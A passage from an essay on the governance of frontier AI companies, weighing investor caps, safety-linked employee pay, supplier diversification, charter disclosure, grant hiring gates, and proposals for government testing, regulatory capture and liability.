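| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | Gains $2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, Romeo would share the losses but not the gains, so he would have a financial reason to oppose a feature that is good for both the company and the public. For the same reason, he would oppose a dangerous early release with the same odds and payoffs. A cap near the current value of an investor's stake discourages risk of every kind. This helps if the company's biggest gambles are product launches rather than safety projects, and at a frontier lab they probably are.

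The larger problem is keeping the cap in place, because the company and its investors can renegotiate it. A company that needs billions of dollars is in a weak position to refuse investors who want a looser cap. OpenAI loosened its caps and eventually removed them, and no comparable lab has kept one.

### Changing how employees are paid

Pay reforms target superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers whose shares give them a reason to favour profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying staff in performance share units, which convert into shares after about three years. Employees would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Companies have already linked executives' pay to goals such as cutting carbon emissions.

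Suppose an employee expects 10,000 shares worth $100 each, and missing a safety goal would reduce the award by a fifth. If an early release breaks the goal but raises the share price to $110, the employee gets $880,000 instead of $1 million. If the price rises to $150, the employee gets $1.2 million. The penalty outweighs the gain only if the price rises by less than 25%, and AI companies' valuations have often risen much faster than that. Any shares the employee already owns would also gain value without a penalty.

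The chapter also says that whoever measures safety would have great power over people's pay, so it suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. It adds that some dangers may appear long after three years, but few recruits would agree to wait decades for their shares. Employees might also hide accidents that would reduce their pay. Rewarding them for finding and reporting problems would be safer.

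The board could drop the safety goals from future awards at any time. No leading AI company has announced that it pays research staff this way, so there is no track record to judge.

The chapter also considers special debt that would let start-ups pay people in cash instead of shares. With a corporate social responsibility bond, the company repays the loan only if it misses its social goals. With flexible low-yield paper, or FLY paper, the company pays little interest, but the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes the existing owners. Under both, drifting from the mission costs shareholders money, and both would be harder to undo than a pay policy because the lenders have a contract. Someone other than the holder of a social responsibility bond should judge whether the company has met its goals, because the holder is repaid only if it has not.

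The main obstacle is finding lenders who will accept such terms. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth about $232 billion, more than 500 times Manifund's estimate of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Social lenders might support a company like Apollo, but they could not replace share-based pay at a frontier lab.

### Depending less on one supplier

A lab can reduce a cloud company's leverage by buying computing power from several suppliers, refusing exclusive contracts and keeping its software easy to move. Weiss advises asking who is "most indispensable to the startup's survival", and these steps make any single supplier less so. Losing a company that provides 90% of a lab's processors would stop almost all work, but a lab that gets a third of its processors from each of three companies could continue after losing one.

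Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did in 2023, since it buys computing power from Google, Amazon and others, and its strategic investors hold shares without ordinary votes. But all its suppliers still profit from its growth, and long contracts commit it to keep paying them. A rule on suppliers should limit how much a lab commits to buy in total as well as how much it buys from one company. Managers could ignore the rule in their next contract unless the board or an outside body had to approve exceptions.

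### Publishing charters and trust agreements

A start-up could publish its charter, trust agreement and investors' special rights, with commercial details such as prices removed, and announce changes before they take effect. Keeping these terms secret makes other safeguards harder to assess. Anthropic's critics spent years guessing which shareholders could override its trust, and Safe Superintelligence has published no charter.

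Publication makes it harder for founders or investors to weaken a safeguard quietly, though it does not prevent them from weakening it. It would also have helped Fried and Reiter, who could not find out how large a majority Anthropic's kill switch required or which decisions needed the approval of the investors' director. A private company can usually stop publishing at any time, although a listed company must disclose its charter and important contracts.

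Anthropic's listing is the best test so far. Its prospectus showed that the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, but published accounts still differ on who can abolish the trust. A short official explanation with worked examples would help most readers more than hundreds of pages of legal documents.

### Grant conditions and hiring gates

A foundation can pay a group in stages, as venture capitalists do, and set conditions for each payment, such as published results, independent directors or notice before the group takes investment. The approach is meant to limit drift and early hiring at small groups, where a few million dollars matters. Either side can undo the arrangement, the foundation by waiving its conditions and the group by finding money elsewhere.

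In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined the lab's board. Two years later Microsoft invested more than 30 times as much. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, so he had no vote during its later crisis. Open Philanthropy had far more leverage at Redwood, where it warned about hiring without a plan but did not make its funding conditional on one.

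A hiring gate would turn that warning into a rule. For example, a foundation could set aside $6 million for a new group whose researchers cost $250,000 each a year. It would first pay $2 million to employ eight people for a year. If outside researchers then reproduced or used one of the group's results, the foundation would release the other $4 million and the group would grow to 16 for another year. If they did not, the $4 million could support the original eight for two more years, so the group could try another idea without dismissing anyone.

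The test has to be hard to pass with weak work. Counting papers would reward quantity, and asking the founders would let them judge themselves. But even good reviewers may miss an unusual idea, so failing the test should limit only expansion, and the original team should be free to continue. Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders took a few people about two weeks, which suggests that such a test would not have prevented the company's most useful result.

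A gate is stronger if the funder holds the money, because founders can ignore a gate they set for themselves. Nobody has tested such gates on safety groups. The evidence for them comes from Redwood's regrets and from Lee and Kim's finding that start-ups that scale early fail more often, but neither proves that a gate would have helped. Leahy's reason for growing fast, that powerful AI may arrive soon, is also an objection to any gate that delays expansion by a year.

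### Can internal governance work without law?

Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, praised some companies' efforts in The Economist in 2024 but argued that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", as TIME quotes them. Their board had full legal authority but lost the dispute with Altman within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that employees and investors who dislike a company's caution can go elsewhere, even if its structure is ideal.

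McDonnell and Rozenshtein think structure still matters because regulation has serious weaknesses too. Officials know less than the companies, research can move abroad, and a government that wants military AI may be a poor judge of its dangers. They propose combining the two:

- Regulators could inspect well-governed labs less often or prefer them for government contracts.
- A federal agency could license AI developers and withdraw the licence of one that behaved dangerously.
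- The government could appoint one or a few directors, enough to learn what the board knows without controlling it.

Weiss would object to rewarding a structure that may work less well than it appears to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge that unusual structures could give regulators "a false sense of security". A regulator could reduce the risk by rewarding powers that a board has shown it can use. It might ask, for instance, whether the directors have their own technical staff and enough money to continue if an investor leaves.

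OpenAI's restructuring supports combining legal oversight with corporate structure. In April 2025 a public letter whose signatories included three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan. After talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI kept nonprofit control, and its safety committee now has powers backed by a legal agreement. The attorneys general could intervene only because OpenAI had begun as a charity, so they would have no comparable power over Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general would have the resources or political strength to supervise OpenAI closely.

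The law can also strengthen a cautious board's position by requiring competing companies to wait too, at least within one country. Otherwise, Fried and Reiter warn, those competitors will take any profitable opportunity the board refuses.

### Mandatory assessments and the charge of capture

The companies have made some of the most detailed proposals themselves. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes lawmakers as slow to act. In June 2026 he wrote that President Trump's order on AI should go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research.

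Under Anthropic's plan, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan would let the government delay or block a dangerous release. California and New York already require some disclosures. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and require each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review.

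In November Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the labs and giving the government power to block risky training. Legal rights of access would solve a problem Apollo had at OpenAI, which decided what its evaluators could examine. But Apollo's conflict of interest would remain if each lab chose and paid its own evaluator.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a mandatory framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would provide almost no check, and a future government could weaken the rule by cutting the centre's budget without changing the law. The institute notes that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster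 and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. In a post published by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had already warned that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

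The worry has some basis. If following the rules cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annualised revenue, while a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4%. The financial thresholds in Anthropic's June plan would exempt most start-ups, but 24/7 Wall St. mentions only a computing threshold in the later bill. That threshold would cover more companies as computing became cheaper. Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection by keeping the financial thresholds and regularly reviewing the computing one.

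Capture explains the rest of the plan less well. Anthropic is asking for the government to have a power that could stop Anthropic's own most valuable products, and for a longer wait before using new models in research than it has accepted voluntarily. It may still hope to influence who writes the tests. People who want strict rules also worry about this. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

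Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of government approval. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026, so there is no record yet of their effect on AI companies. Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent ordinary accidents without requiring officials to understand its models. It works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and a court can award compensation only afterwards.
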